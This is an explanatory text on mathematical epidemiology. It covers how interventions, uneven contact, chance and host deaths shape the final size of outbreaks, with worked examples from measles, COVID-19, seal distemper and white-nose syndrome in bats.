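The infections that a temporary measure can prevent are those from overshoot. In *What is the best control strategy for multiple infectious disease outbreaks?*, Handel, Longini and Antia (2006) compared measures that were too weak, too strong and optimal. A weak measure leaves some overshoot. A very strong one keeps most hosts susceptible, so the outbreak can resume at full strength once the measure ends. The optimal measure lets the susceptible share fall to 1/R0 and no further.

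Suppose that R0 is 2 and a strict lockdown almost ends an outbreak after 20 per cent of people have been infected. If normal contact resumes while a few cases remain, the final-size relation, adjusted for 80 per cent of people still being susceptible, predicts that 71 per cent will be infected in total. If the lockdown had held infections to 5 per cent, the total would be 78 per cent, only slightly below the 79.7 per cent expected without any measures. The second wave overshoots in both cases.

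The proof that an outbreak ends below the threshold number of susceptible hosts also applies here, because it only concerns the period after contact returns to normal. As long as any infection remains, a temporary cut in contact can't leave more than 1/R0 of hosts uninfected in the end. According to *Minimizing the Epidemic Final Size while Containing the Infected Peak Prevalence* (2021), the only way to get close to that limit is to lift the measures when the susceptible share is near 1/R0 and almost nobody is infected.

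A short, strict lockdown can do this if it starts near the peak. *How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?* (Bliman and Duprez, 2020) calculates the best starting date for a lockdown of a given length and strictness. Its example uses estimates for COVID-19 in France in spring 2020, when R0 was about 2.9, so at most 34.5 per cent of people could escape infection.

| Length of lockdown | Share never infected if transmission stops completely | Share never infected if transmission falls to 23% of normal |
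|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 30 days | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| 60 days | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| 90 days | 34.0% | 33.1% |

If a lockdown stops transmission completely, the best time to start it to minimise total infections is exactly when the population reaches the herd immunity threshold. For the less strict lockdown, it is two or three days earlier. However, almost 30 per cent of the population, about twenty million people, would be infected at once at the peak, which Bliman and Duprez consider unsustainable. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021) found in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* that reducing the peak requires an earlier start. The date that minimises total infections is therefore not the best one for hospitals.

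A milder cut that begins early and lasts throughout the outbreak can reach the same final size with a lower peak. Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, derive its strength by putting s = 1/R0 into the final-size relation and solving for the reduced reproduction number. Transmission has to fall by a fraction

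c = 1 − ln R0/(R0 − 1)

For R0 = 2, the required reduction in transmission is 31 per cent. A smaller reduction leaves some overshoot, and a larger one allows a resurgence after people return to normal contact. For R0 = 2.9, transmission has to fall by 44 per cent, to 56 per cent of its normal level. Bliman and Duprez also find a level of 56 per cent for the mildest lockdown that can get arbitrarily close to the threshold if it lasts long enough.

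The best time to start an intervention may differ between groups. Fung, Antia and Handel (2012) modelled adults and children with separate reproduction numbers in *How to Minimize the Attack Rate during Multiple Influenza Outbreaks*. The best starting dates for the two groups differed if they never infected each other, but even modest transmission between them synchronised their outbreaks, so the dates coincided.

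All these results assume that the infection is still present when the measures end or that it returns later. In the equations, the number of cases can become tiny but never reaches zero, so, as Kollepara and colleagues acknowledge, they can't represent places such as New Zealand, which eliminated COVID-19 long before reaching the threshold. Elimination can spare far more than 1/R0 of a population, but those spared remain susceptible and need border controls or a vaccine to stay uninfected.

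## Real outbreaks: uneven contact, chance and measured attack rates

The final-size relation treats all hosts as equally easy to infect and equally likely to meet one another. In real populations, some people have weaker immune defences, more visitors or a more crowded workplace than others, and an infection tends to reach them first. The hosts still susceptible are then harder to infect than the average host was at the start. The outbreak therefore slows sooner and usually infects fewer hosts than the relation predicts.

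### A community with two groups

Suppose a community of 1,000 hosts has two equal groups, and hosts in one group catch the infection three times as easily as hosts in the other. If the average susceptibility is 1, the groups have susceptibilities of 1.5 and 0.5. All infected hosts are equally infectious, and R0 is 2.

Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2026), in *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations*, give a final-size relation for such populations. Let A be the force of infection on a host of average susceptibility, added up over the whole outbreak. A host with susceptibility λ (lambda) escapes with probability e^(−λA), so the share of the community that escapes is

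s = ½e^(−0.5A) + ½e^(−1.5A)

As in a uniform community, A is R0 times the share infected:

A = 2(1 − s)

The solution is A = 1.366 and s = 0.317.

| | Less susceptible half | More susceptible half | Whole community | Uniform community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 247 | 436 | 683 | 797 |
| Never infected | 253 | 64 | 317 | 203 |

Part of the difference arises because the same exposure infects fewer hosts in a mixed community. A total force of infection of 1.366 leaves 31.7 per cent of hosts uninfected here, but would leave 25.5 per cent uninfected if all 1,000 had a susceptibility of 1. The lower susceptibility of one half prevents more infections than the higher susceptibility of the other half adds, because the curve e^(−λA) bends upwards as λ changes. Fewer infections then reduce everyone's exposure, from 1.594 in the uniform community to 1.366.

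The make-up of the susceptible group changes during the outbreak, although each host's susceptibility stays the same. By the end, four in five uninfected hosts belong to the less susceptible half, and the group's average susceptibility has fallen from 1 to 0.70. The herd immunity threshold is also lower, at 42 per cent instead of 50.

This selection only works if the differences between hosts last. Someone who goes out every night one week and stays home the next is at high risk only temporarily, and Izyumtseva and colleagues note that a model with such fluctuations would behave differently. Diekmann and colleagues argue that real outbreaks are a reason to drop the assumption that traits are fixed. The two-group calculation probably overstates the effect for a population whose habits change quickly.

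### When unevenness lowers the final size and when it raises it

Ball (1985), in *Deterministic and stochastic epidemics with several kinds of susceptibles*, proved the general result that infection spreads more when all hosts are equally susceptible than when susceptibility varies around the same average. This holds both in the differential equations and in the model that includes chance.

Andreasen (2011), in *The Final Size of an Epidemic*, extended the comparison to populations in which hosts also differ in how much they transmit. Here R0 needs a more careful definition, because a case in one group may infect more hosts than a case in another. One first lists how many hosts in each group a case from each group would infect. R0 is the factor by which cases multiply per generation once the early outbreak has settled into a steady mix of groups. (In mathematical terms, it is the largest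 eigenvalue of the table of these numbers.)

Andreasen assumed that each group receives contacts in proportion to the number it makes. He proved that, under this assumption, an uneven population has a smaller final size than a uniform one with the same R0, as long as the groups that catch the infection more easily also transmit it more. Differences in contact rates meet this condition, since a host with three times as many contacts has three times as many chances to catch the infection and to pass it on. If the two groups in the example differed in contacts instead of susceptibility, with R0 still 2, the final size would be 63 per cent.

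The result can reverse if the most susceptible hosts transmit least. In Andreasen's counterexample, the population again has two equal groups and R0 is 2. Hosts in the second group are extremely susceptible but can't transmit at all. The first group sustains the outbreak alone and has the usual final size of 79.7 per cent, while everyone in the second group catches the infection. Overall, 89.8 per cent of the population is infected, 1.127 times the figure for a uniform population. If instead all transmission takes place within a highly susceptible half, the other half escapes almost entirely and the final size is 39.8 per cent. Andreasen leaves open whether cases in which more susceptible hosts are less infectious matter in biology.

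The measured effect of unevenness also depends on which uniform population is used for comparison. Izyumtseva and colleagues show this by matching the average exposure a host can withstand before infection, rather than average susceptibility. For the two-group community, the matching uniform population has a susceptibility of 0.75 and therefore an R0 of 1.5. Its final size is 58 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in the two-group community, so by this comparison unevenness raises the final size.

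### Networks of transmitting links

A contact network shows which hosts meet. *Bounding the Size and Probability of Epidemics on Networks* (2008) distinguishes the paths a disease could follow through this network from those it will follow if it reaches them. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, construct the second kind of path from the first. They draw a random infectious period for each host, then decide for each pair of contacts whether the infection would pass in one direction, both or neither. This gives the diagram of arrows used earlier to derive the final-size relation, except that arrows now run only between hosts who meet. The outbreak infects every host that can be reached from the first case by following the arrows.

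In a large network where outbreaks can take off, the arrows connect a core of hosts that can all reach one another. A first case starts a large outbreak if it can reach the core, so the chance of a large outbreak is the share of hosts that can. The outbreak then infects every host the core can reach, and their share of the population is its final size.

These two shares can differ, as Kenah and Robins found in correcting an earlier model by M. E. J. Newman. Newman had treated transmission along each link as independent. Suppose every host has two contacts, and half of hosts always transmit while the other half never do. The first case infects nobody with probability one half. If the two transmissions were independent, each with probability one half, that probability would be one quarter, because both would have to fail. Newman's method gives the correct final size but the wrong chance of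 a large outbreak. Ma and Earn proved that super-spreaders need not change the final size for the same reason, even though they make outbreaks less likely to take off.

Differences in the number of contacts do change the final size. Suppose that every host has four contacts, and that an infected host transmits along each link with probability T. Let u be the chance that one particular contact does not infect a given host. Either transmission along the link fails, or the contact itself escapes infection from its three other contacts:

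u = 1 − T + T × u³

The host escapes if all four contacts fail to infect it, so s = u⁴. For comparison, in a second network, also joined at random, half of the hosts have two contacts and half have six.

| Chance of transmission along a link | Final size with four contacts each | Final size with two or six contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 79% |
| 30% | no large outbreak | 32% |

Uneven contact lowers the final size in the first row and makes a large outbreak possible in the second. When T is 30 per cent and everyone has four contacts, a newly infected host has three contacts left to infect and causes 0.9 new cases on average. In the uneven network, a link is three times as likely to lead to a host with six contacts as to one with two, so a newly infected host has an average of four contacts left and causes an average of 1.2 new cases.

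Leibenzon and Assaf (2023), in *Heterogeneity can markedly increase final outbreak size in the SIR model*, found this reversal for several distributions of contacts. With an average of 20 contacts per host, some unevenness raised the final size whenever R0 was below about 1.84. This threshold approaches 1.65 as the average number of contacts grows. They define R0 as the infection rate for a host with the average number of contacts, divided by the recovery rate, so unlike Andreasen's R0, it doesn't rise when contacts become more uneven. The two results are compatible because of this difference in definition.

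Andreasen's comparison is more relevant to a forecast made during an outbreak. Epidemiologists often estimate R0 from the early growth in cases, which reflects the influence of the best-connected people, so putting that R0 into the simple formula will usually overstate the final size. The overstatement can be larger when a host's contacts also know one another. *Effects of Heterogeneous and Clustered Contact Patterns on Infectious Disease Dynamics* reports that, in this case, assuming average infectiousness for everyone gives only an upper bound on epidemic size.

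### Introductions that die out by chance

Chance can spare a whole population. The probability that an outbreak from a single case dies out early, given earlier as 1/R0, follows from the constant rates of transmission and removal. Call it q. With probability γ/(β + γ), the first case is removed before it transmits and the chain ends. Otherwise it infects someone, and two chains then have to die out:

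q = γ/(β + γ) + β/(β + γ) × q²

The solutions are 1 and γ/β, and the smaller one is correct. If R0 is above one, this is γ/β, or 1/R0.

Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, simulated 10,000 introductions of a single case into a community of 1,000 people, with R0 = 1.5. The formula predicts that 66.7 per cent will die out early, and 67.8 per cent did. Nearly all the others ended within 100 infections of the 583 that the final-size relation predicts, and hardly any outbreaks were of intermediate size.

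Early extinction soon becomes unlikely as cases accumulate. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* gives the chance of extinction as (1/R0)^I when I hosts are infected. This chance falls below 1 per cent once about 5/ln R0 hosts are infected, which is seven for R0 = 2 but 52 for R0 = 1.1.

Uneven transmission makes extinction more common. The Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass from person to person, caused a cluster of severe illness on a cruise ship in 2026. In *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) simulated what might happen if one infected person brought it into a community. They took R0 to be 2.12, for which the constant-rate formula gives a 47 per cent chance of extinction. But their data came from an Argentine outbreak in 2018–2019 in which a few patients caused most of the infections. With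 transmission this uneven, more than 70 per cent of simulated introductions died out within 120 days without control measures. When they removed super-spreading from the simulation, the share of outbreaks with fewer than 50 cases after four months fell from about 75 to 45 per cent. All these figures depend on data from one small outbreak.

British universities in autumn 2020 provide a rough test with real introductions, because students arrived from places with different infection rates. *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students* estimated a 95.8 per cent chance that the chain from one introduced case would die out, counting only outbreaks of at least 200 cases. At that rate, a university would need about 16 introduced cases for an even chance of an outbreak. If transmission and recovery had constant rates, the estimate would imply an R0 of only 1.04. Infection control and uneven transmission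 probably both made chains more likely to die out, but the estimate doesn't separate their effects.

### Measles in the Faroe Islands, 1846

The share of a population infected in an outbreak is called its attack rate. Measles severely tests the claim that some hosts escape infection, because its R0 is so high. It returned to the Faroe Islands in 1846 after a 65-year absence, and the Danish government sent Peter Panum to investigate. He traced contacts in each town, and his report, *Observations Made During the Epidemic of Measles on the Faroe Islands*, made the outbreak a classic of epidemiology. Falk Library's *A natural experiment*, a short account from the University of Pittsburgh, reports that about 6,000 of the 7,782 inhabitants caught the disease.

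The attack rate was therefore about 77 per cent, and almost 1,800 people escaped infection. With the R0 of 12.5 from the earlier measles example, the final-size relation gives an expected number of escapes of 0.03, or effectively none. R0 would have to be 1.9, which is implausibly low for measles, for depletion of susceptible people alone to explain the observed attack rate.

Some of those who escaped must have been immune because they were old enough to have had measles in the previous outbreak. But people over 65 can hardly have made up 23 per cent of the islands' population. Many of the others probably lived in isolated places that the infection never reached, and some mild cases may have gone unrecorded. The total for the islands doesn't support the outbreak's reputation for infecting almost every susceptible person, though that may be true of the villages measles reached.

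### COVID-19 in Manaus, 2020

Nguyen and colleagues compared their theory of overshoot with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, a city of about two million people in the Brazilian Amazon. They treated the wave as practically unmitigated, although the city did take some measures. Their data came from Buss and colleagues, who had used antibodies in donated blood to estimate the share of people infected.

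Nguyen and colleagues took R0 to be about 2.3, the effective reproduction number in mid-March. They used their graph to predict an overshoot of about 29 per cent for this value. In the data, the effective reproduction number first fell to one in late April, when 36 per cent of people had been infected. Another 30 per cent caught the virus by mid-August, which they took as the end of the wave. They concluded that a simple SIR model can approximate the outbreak.

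The agreement on overshoot is less convincing alongside the model's other predictions.

| | SIR model with R0 = 2.3 | Estimates for Manaus |
|---|---|---|
| Infected when the effective reproduction number reached one | 56.5% | 36% |
| Infected afterwards | 29.7% | 30% |
| Total infected | 86.2% | 66% |
| Effective reproduction number at the end | 0.3 | about 1 |

The model overstates both the threshold and the total by 20 percentage points, so the errors cancel in the difference between them. In the model, overshoot occurs while the effective reproduction number falls well below one, but in Manaus that number stayed around one for more than three months. The later infections look more like steady transmission that something was limiting than the tail of an unchecked outbreak.

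That could have been uneven susceptibility or reduced contact. If susceptibility varied according to a gamma distribution, a common assumption, a threshold of 36 per cent would imply a final size of about 59 per cent. If everyone was equally susceptible but people permanently cut their contacts by about a third, the final-size relation gives 62 per cent. Both figures are close enough to the estimated 66 per cent that we can't tell from the totals which explanation is correct.

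The estimate of 66 per cent is open to dispute. Blood donors are not a random sample of a city, and the figure includes a correction for people whose antibodies had faded by the time of the test. If that correction is too large, the estimate overstates the size of the first wave. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the correction and on the accuracy of the antibody tests.

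The doubts grew when a second wave overwhelmed the city's hospitals around the turn of 2021. If 66 per cent of people had been fully immune to a virus with an R0 of 2.3, each case would have caused only about 0.8 new cases, and no large outbreak could have started. The title of Buss and colleagues' paper gave an attack rate of three-quarters, which would have lowered the number to about 0.6. Either fewer people had been infected than estimated from antibodies, or immunity had faded, or the virus had changed.

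These explanations can all be true at once. The second wave involved a new variant, Gamma. To spread in a population where 66 per cent were fully immune, Gamma would have needed an R0 above 2.9, but a lower value would have been enough if earlier infection gave only partial protection. We therefore can't infer from the second wave alone how quickly immunity faded. The final-size relation assumes lasting immunity to an unchanging infection, so it can at best describe a single wave in Manaus. People who escaped the first wave were still at risk in the second, and some of those already infected may have been too.

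### How much of the escape is due to depletion

About 3,700 people were aboard the cruise ship Diamond Princess when COVID-19 spread there in February 2020, and about 700 of them, or 19 per cent, tested positive. Outbreaks are easier to measure on a closed ship than in a city, since everyone aboard is known and few people come or go. But this low attack rate is mainly evidence about what happens when people intervene, because the Japanese authorities confined passengers to their cabins partway through the outbreak and later took people off the ship.

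Multiplying R0 by the share of people never infected gives what the effective reproduction number would have been at the end of the outbreak if people had mixed evenly and not changed their behaviour. If it is above one, depletion alone can't have ended the outbreak.

| Outbreak | Share infected | R0 | R0 × share never infected | Share that would escape by the final-size relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
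| Measles, Faroe Islands, 1846 | 77% | 12.5 | 2.9 | 0.0004% |
| COVID-19, Manaus, to August 2020 | 66% | 2.3 | 0.8 | 14% |
| COVID-19, Diamond Princess, 2020 | 19% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 14% |

(The R0 for the ship is the Manaus value. Crowding may have made the true one higher, which would strengthen the conclusion.)

The depletion of susceptible people in an evenly mixed population explains practically none of the escape from infection on the Faroe Islands. In Manaus, where 34% of people escaped infection, it would account for 14 percentage points. On the Diamond Princess, where 81% escaped, it would account for at most 14. The rest reflects uneven exposure, isolation, earlier immunity, quarantine and changed behaviour. In the simulations in *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics*, changed behaviour usually leaves more people uninfected.

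The division is only approximate, because these causes interact. Uneven exposure works partly through depletion, since the outbreak infects the most exposed people first. In Manaus, depletion with even mixing would have lowered the effective reproduction number from 2.3 to about 1.5 by late April, when it was estimated to be one. Depletion therefore accounted for a large part of the slowdown, though it can't explain why a third of the city was still uninfected in August.

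## When infection kills: why the contact rule decides whether anyone is spared

A common explanation of why plagues leave survivors assumes that contacts become rarer as hosts die, which is true of some species but not others. As the remaining hosts become more spread out, a deadly pathogen eventually kills most infected hosts before they meet another they could infect. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) describes the simple models behind this explanation, in which the pathogen vanishes below a certain density of hosts, before the host species dies out.

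Hosts that escape infection are only some of those alive at the end. Let f be the fatality, the share of infected hosts that die. The survivors are the share s that never caught the infection, plus the infected hosts that recovered:

share alive at the end = s + (1 − f)(1 − s)

As long as f is below 1, some infected hosts recover, so a large population has survivors no matter how its contacts change. If the infection kills every host that catches it, the only survivors are those that were never infected.

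### When contacts thin out as hosts die

Suppose that each host's contacts fall in proportion to the number of hosts alive, so that a population reduced by half has half as many contacts per head. Ecologists call this density dependence. Let n be the number of hosts alive as a share of the starting population. An infected host then makes βn infectious contacts per day, and a share S/n of the living hosts it meets is susceptible. It therefore infects

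βn × S/n = βS

hosts per day. The number alive has cancelled out, which leaves the equations of the SIR model, with γ as the combined rate of recovery and death. Brauer, in *Epidemic Models I*, derives the final-size relation from equations with a single rate at which hosts leave the infected group, and it makes no difference to the derivation whether they leave by recovering or by dying. For a given R0, the escape fraction is the same at any fatality. With R0 = 2 it is 20.3 per cent, whether every infected host recovers or every one dies.

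An immune host protects others by taking up contacts that might have gone to susceptible hosts. A dead host takes up no contacts, but under density dependence the contacts it would have had don't happen, so susceptible hosts are no worse off than if it had survived and become immune. The outbreak still ends with some hosts uninfected, but the pathogen's deadliness isn't the reason, because a harmless virus with the same R0 would leave just as many uninfected.

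### When each host keeps the same number of contacts

Animals that crowd together may each have as many neighbours after half the group dies as before. *On the Final Size of Epidemics within Herds* (Diekmann, De Koeijer and Metz, 1996) works out what happens if each host keeps the same number of contacts however few hosts remain. Many ecologists call this frequency-dependent transmission, because a host's risk depends on the share of living hosts that are infected.

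An infected host now makes β infectious contacts per day at any population size, and a share S/n of them reaches susceptible hosts. The susceptible share and the share alive fall at the rates

dS/dt = −βSI/n

dn/dt = −fγI

Infected hosts leave their group at the rate γI, and a fraction f of them leave by dying. Dividing the first equation by the second removes both time and I:

dS/dn = (R0/f) × S/n

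Since S and n both start at 1, integrating gives

ln S = (R0/f) ln n

S = n^(R0/f)

At the end of the outbreak, S has fallen to s. The share alive is s + (1 − f)(1 − s), which simplifies to 1 − f(1 − s), so

s = (1 − f(1 − s))^(R0/f)

As f approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches e^(−R0(1 − s)), which gives the usual final-size relation. At higher fatality, fewer hosts escape infection than under density dependence. The following figures are for R0 = 2.

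| Fatality | Never infected, density-dependent contact | Alive at the end, density-dependent contact | Never infected, constant contact | Alive at the end, constant contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 20.3% | 100% | 20.3% | 100% |
| 50% | 20.3% | 60.2% | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90% | 20.3% | 28.3% | 0.7% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |

When f = 1, the relation becomes s = s^R0. If R0 is above one, the only solutions are s = 1, which means no outbreak, and s = 0, so an outbreak that starts leaves no susceptible hosts. No host recovers, so every living host is either susceptible or infected. The infected share is n − n^R0, which stays positive until n reaches zero. With R0 = 2, when only 10 per cent of the original population is alive, 9 per cent is infected and 1 per cent is susceptible. Susceptible hosts then meet almost only infected ones, so they catch the infection at a rate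 close to β. Infected hosts die at the lower rate γ, so the infection lasts until no susceptible hosts are left.

In this outbreak, the effective reproduction number falls below one when half of the population has died. A quarter of the original population is still susceptible at that point, and all of these hosts later catch the infection. In *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* (2011), Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues expect lethal infections to drive their hosts extinct under constant contact if R0 is above 2. In a closed population without births, any R0 above 1 is enough.

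Diekmann and colleagues distinguish two effects of fatality. The direct effect is that infected hosts die. The indirect effect is that more hosts catch the infection, because dead hosts, unlike immune ones, don't take up contacts that infected hosts could have with susceptible ones. With R0 = 1.5 and a fatality of 50 per cent, 29 per cent of the population would die from the direct effect alone, and 38 per cent die when both effects are included. The indirect effect is small when R0 is high, because few hosts would escape infection even without it.

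The exact relation requires an infected host's risk of dying on a given day to be proportional to how much pathogen it is spreading. Constant rates of transmission and death meet this condition. Diekmann and colleagues consider the condition reasonable when the pathogen causes illness by multiplying in the organs that shed it, and less so when the damage occurs elsewhere. They left the general case open.

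*An age-of-infection model with both symptomatic and asymptomatic infections* (2021) gives limits on the escape fraction for a more general model with deaths. The usual relation gives the upper limit, and the same relation with R0/(1 − f) in place of R0 gives the lower one. For R0 = 2 and a fatality of 50 per cent, the escape fraction lies between 2.0 and 20.3 per cent. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about when hosts die. If an infection killed everyone it infected, but only long after the outbreak was over, the usual 20.3 per cent would escape even under constant contact.

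### Whether killing quickly protects the rest

A pathogen that kills fast gives its host little time to transmit, which lowers R0. Suppose that the contact rate is constant, an infected host makes 0.5 infectious contacts per day, and its chance of recovering is 0.1 per day. Adding a daily chance of death shortens the infectious period.

| Chance of death per day | Fatality | R0 | Never infected | Alive at the end |
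|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.8% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 1.25 | 26% | 44% |
| 0.4 or more | 80% or more | 1 or less | no large outbreak | nearly everyone |

In this example, faster killing protects hosts from infection, and if it is fast enough it prevents the outbreak. But it doesn't guarantee survivors when R0 is above one. If infected hosts never recover and die after four days on average, R0 is 2 and, according to the equations, nobody survives. The same happens if they die after three days, which gives an R0 of 1.5. The outbreak fails only if they die within two days on average. Diekmann and colleagues' R0 already accounts for early death, because they multiply the chance of transmitting on each day of the illness by the chance that the host is still alive.

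### Distemper in seals

The 1996 analysis grew out of a study of phocine distemper, a viral disease of seals. Outbreaks killed around 23,000 harbour seals in Europe in 1988 and 30,000 in 2002 (Harris, Travis and Harwood, 2008, *Evaluating the Influence of Epidemiological Parameters and Host Ecology*). Seals resting on a sandbank lie about equally far apart whatever the size of the colony, so a colony shrunk by deaths may occupy less sand. Diekmann and colleagues cite an analysis of outbreaks which found that R0 did not depend on colony size, as expected under constant contact.

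De Koeijer, Diekmann and Reijnders (1998), in *Modelling the spread of phocine distemper virus among harbour seals*, found that a model with constant local density fit the 1988 data better than the standard model. In their model, the survival of infected seals disproportionately affected the intensity of the outbreak. They concluded that if marine pollution had made infected seals more likely to die, it had also indirectly made the outbreak worse.

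The evidence from the 2002 outbreak was less clear. *Stage-structured transmission of phocine distemper virus in the Dutch 2002 outbreak* (Klepac, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2009) compared models using the dates on which seals washed ashore. The best fit combined density dependence with uneven mixing between age groups, although the pattern among adults and juveniles supported a contact rate that does not depend on density. The paper estimated R0 to be between 2 and 2.5.

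The death toll alone isn't enough to determine which contact rule applied. Rijks, Van de Bildt and colleagues (2005), in *Phocine Distemper Outbreak, the Netherlands, 2002*, put cumulative deaths at 54 per cent of the seal population. With even mixing and R0 = 2, that toll is consistent with density-dependent contact if 68 per cent of infected seals died, in which case 20 per cent of the population would have escaped infection. It is also consistent with a constant contact rate if 58 per cent of infected seals died, in which case 7 per cent would have escaped.

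Antibodies in the surviving seals would be more informative. For R0 between 2 and 2.5, density dependence implies that 56 to 77 per cent of the survivors had been infected, while constant contact implies 85 to 93 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, but uneven mixing could make the difference less clear.

The seals' contacts also changed with the seasons. Harbour seals spend more time ashore while breeding and moulting, and in both years the spread slowed after the moult. Harris and colleagues concluded from simulations that the two outbreaks most likely differed because contact varied between regions and over time. A change in the seals' habits can therefore end transmission before there are too few susceptible animals to sustain it.

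### Which rule suits which hosts

In studies that Ferrari and colleagues reviewed, R0 for measles, whooping cough, diphtheria and scarlet fever was about the same in human populations of different sizes, which supports constant contact. Results for a herpes disease in pigs also supported constant contact, but an experiment on a bacterial infection in brushtail possums fitted density dependence instead. The studies did not fit the usual expectation that sexually transmitted diseases follow constant contact and infections caught directly from neighbours follow density dependence.

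People also have more contacts where more people live. *First- and second-order social contact network structure in southern China* reports that residents of denser areas of Guangdong province made more contacts outside the home. A contact rule between the two extremes probably fits people best, because classrooms and households limit how many people a child meets, but shops and buses are busier in a city.

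The same is true of many wild animals. *Density-dependent network structuring within and across wild animal systems* combined 36 datasets on 58,667 animals. Animals in denser areas generally had more connections, but in three quarters of the comparisons, connections rose less steeply at high density. Density correlated more strongly with sharing space (0.45 on average) than with social contact (0.22). An infection that spreads through soil or droppings may therefore depend more on density than one that spreads when animals meet.

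Most of these studies compare large populations with small ones, which only indirectly tests what happens when a single population shrinks. Experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu in turkeys illustrate the problem. In *Quantifying Transmission of Highly Pathogenic and Low Pathogenicity H7N1 Avian Influenza*, the combined results from groups of different sizes were about 3,500 times as probable under constant contact as under density dependence. Within each group, the two rules fitted almost equally well, so nearly all the evidence for constant contact came from comparing groups.

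Ferrari and colleagues found the same tension in data on measles and seal distemper. R0 stayed nearly constant across populations of different sizes, but within a single population transmission fell as if it depended on density. They explain this with contact networks. If a host has six regular contacts whether it lives in a village or a city, R0 is similar in both places. If three of those contacts die and the host doesn't replace them, it has three left. In such a network, a dead contact blocks transmission just as an immune one does, so the number of hosts that escape doesn't depend on fatality. Contact stays constant during an outbreak only if the survivors form new contacts with one another.

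It is hard to predict from measles whether people would do so in a very lethal epidemic. Survivors might move in with relatives and gather where food and care remained, or they might stay apart. Similar values of R0 in villages and cities are consistent with either response.

### Bats that did and did not regroup

White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease of hibernating bats, allows a more direct comparison because researchers followed colonies as they shrank. In *Sociality, density-dependence and microclimates determine the persistence of populations*, Langwig, Frick and colleagues (2012) analysed counts of 120 populations of six species in the north-eastern United States. Thirty-two of these populations died out. In two species that mostly roost alone, smaller colonies suffered smaller declines, as density dependence predicts. In two species that hibernate in tight clusters, declines were equally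 severe even when colony sizes differed by a factor of up to 10,000.

The later course of the disease fitted these patterns only partly. Populations of the solitary tri-coloured bat levelled off at an expected average of about six animals per site. The northern long-eared bat is also solitary, but none of its populations remained after five years. Its decline was density-dependent, but still too steep in the smallest colonies for them to survive.

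Among the clustering species, the share of little brown bats roosting alone rose from about 1 per cent before the disease arrived to about 45 per cent afterwards. Most of their remaining populations stabilised at between 2 and 20 per cent of their former size. The share of Indiana bats roosting alone rose only from 0.3 to about 10 per cent, and their numbers kept falling. Langwig and colleagues suggest that roosting alone reduced transmission enough for little brown bats to persist.

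These counts measured survival, not infection, so they can't show how many bats escaped the fungus. The cause of the pattern is also uncertain. *Determining the role of density-dependent effects in disease induced population impacts* found no density-dependent declines in the years when transmission depended on density. The amount of fungus in the environment did depend on density and probably contributed to the declines. The bats still show that a species that loses most of its members may not keep its old contact pattern, which neither simple rule allows for.

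### Contacts that level off

Several studies of lethal diseases point to a rule between the two extremes, under which contacts stay nearly constant until few hosts are left, then fall. *African swine fever in wild boar* compared contact rules and found that one of this kind best matched outbreaks in the Baltic states. *Frequency‐dependent transmission of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in eastern newts* found that constant contact best fit the spread of a skin fungus, with an R0 of 4.9. At densities typical of the wild, newts touch each other at least 90 times a day, and a single touch from an infected newt almost always transmits the fungus, so halving these contacts would make little difference. It would begin to matter only at very low densities.

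To model levelling off, we can make each host's contacts proportional to n/(h + n). Contacts then stay near their original level until few hosts remain if h is small, and fall almost in proportion to the number alive if h is large. Dividing the equations as before gives the constant-contact relation with f/(1 + h) in place of the fatality f. An infection that always kills therefore has the same escape fraction as a less deadly one under constant contact, so some hosts escape at any finite R0.

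The number of hosts spared can be very small. With h = 1/9, surviving hosts still have 53 per cent of their original contacts when nine in ten hosts have died. An always fatal infection with R0 = 2 then spares 0.7 per cent of the population, or seven hosts in a colony of 1,000. McCallum and colleagues point out that chance events can wipe out a population that disease has made so small. The species may therefore die out even if some hosts are certain to escape infection.

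### Why recorded extinctions are few

Clear cases of a pathogen wiping out its host species are rare. Ferrari and colleagues cite a review of 43 empirical papers, only one of which gave direct evidence of an extinction caused by disease. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, which discusses a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, found no known case of a single-host pathogen driving its host species entirely extinct. According to McCallum and colleagues, the guarantee of survivors can also fail when other host species tolerate the infection or the pathogen persists in the environment, because these sources keep infecting the last susceptible hosts.

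The record is some evidence that a pathogen with a single host has difficulty wiping that host out, even where the contact rate seems to stay constant as hosts die. Fatality is often below 100 per cent, and contacts may fall when few hosts remain. But the record is incomplete, because a pathogen that killed off its only host would have disappeared with it, and McCallum and colleagues note that the cause of an extinction is hard to prove once the species is gone.

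Hosts can also evolve. Balstad and Baskett (2026), in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, simulated populations in which some hosts carried genes that protected them against a new disease. Some populations died out, some recovered because the protective genes spread, and others recovered because the disease disappeared while the genes were still rare. One of their real examples is the Tasmanian devil, which suffers from a cancer spread through bites, often during mating. The cancer remained common as devil numbers fell, which suggests that contact between devils stayed nearly constant. Some local populations lost up to 90 per cent of their animals, but devils have since evolved some immunity.

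## Persistent infection: what happens when hosts never stop transmitting

In the models so far, every infected host eventually stops transmitting because it recovers with immunity or dies. But herpes viruses stay in the body for life and can repeatedly become infectious, and a computer running a worm may keep sending copies until somebody cleans it or switches it off. The SI model describes the extreme case, in which an infected host transmits at a constant rate forever.

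### The logistic curve

Without removal, γ is zero and every host is either susceptible or infected, so S = 1 − I. The SIR equations then reduce to

dI/dt = βI(1 − I)

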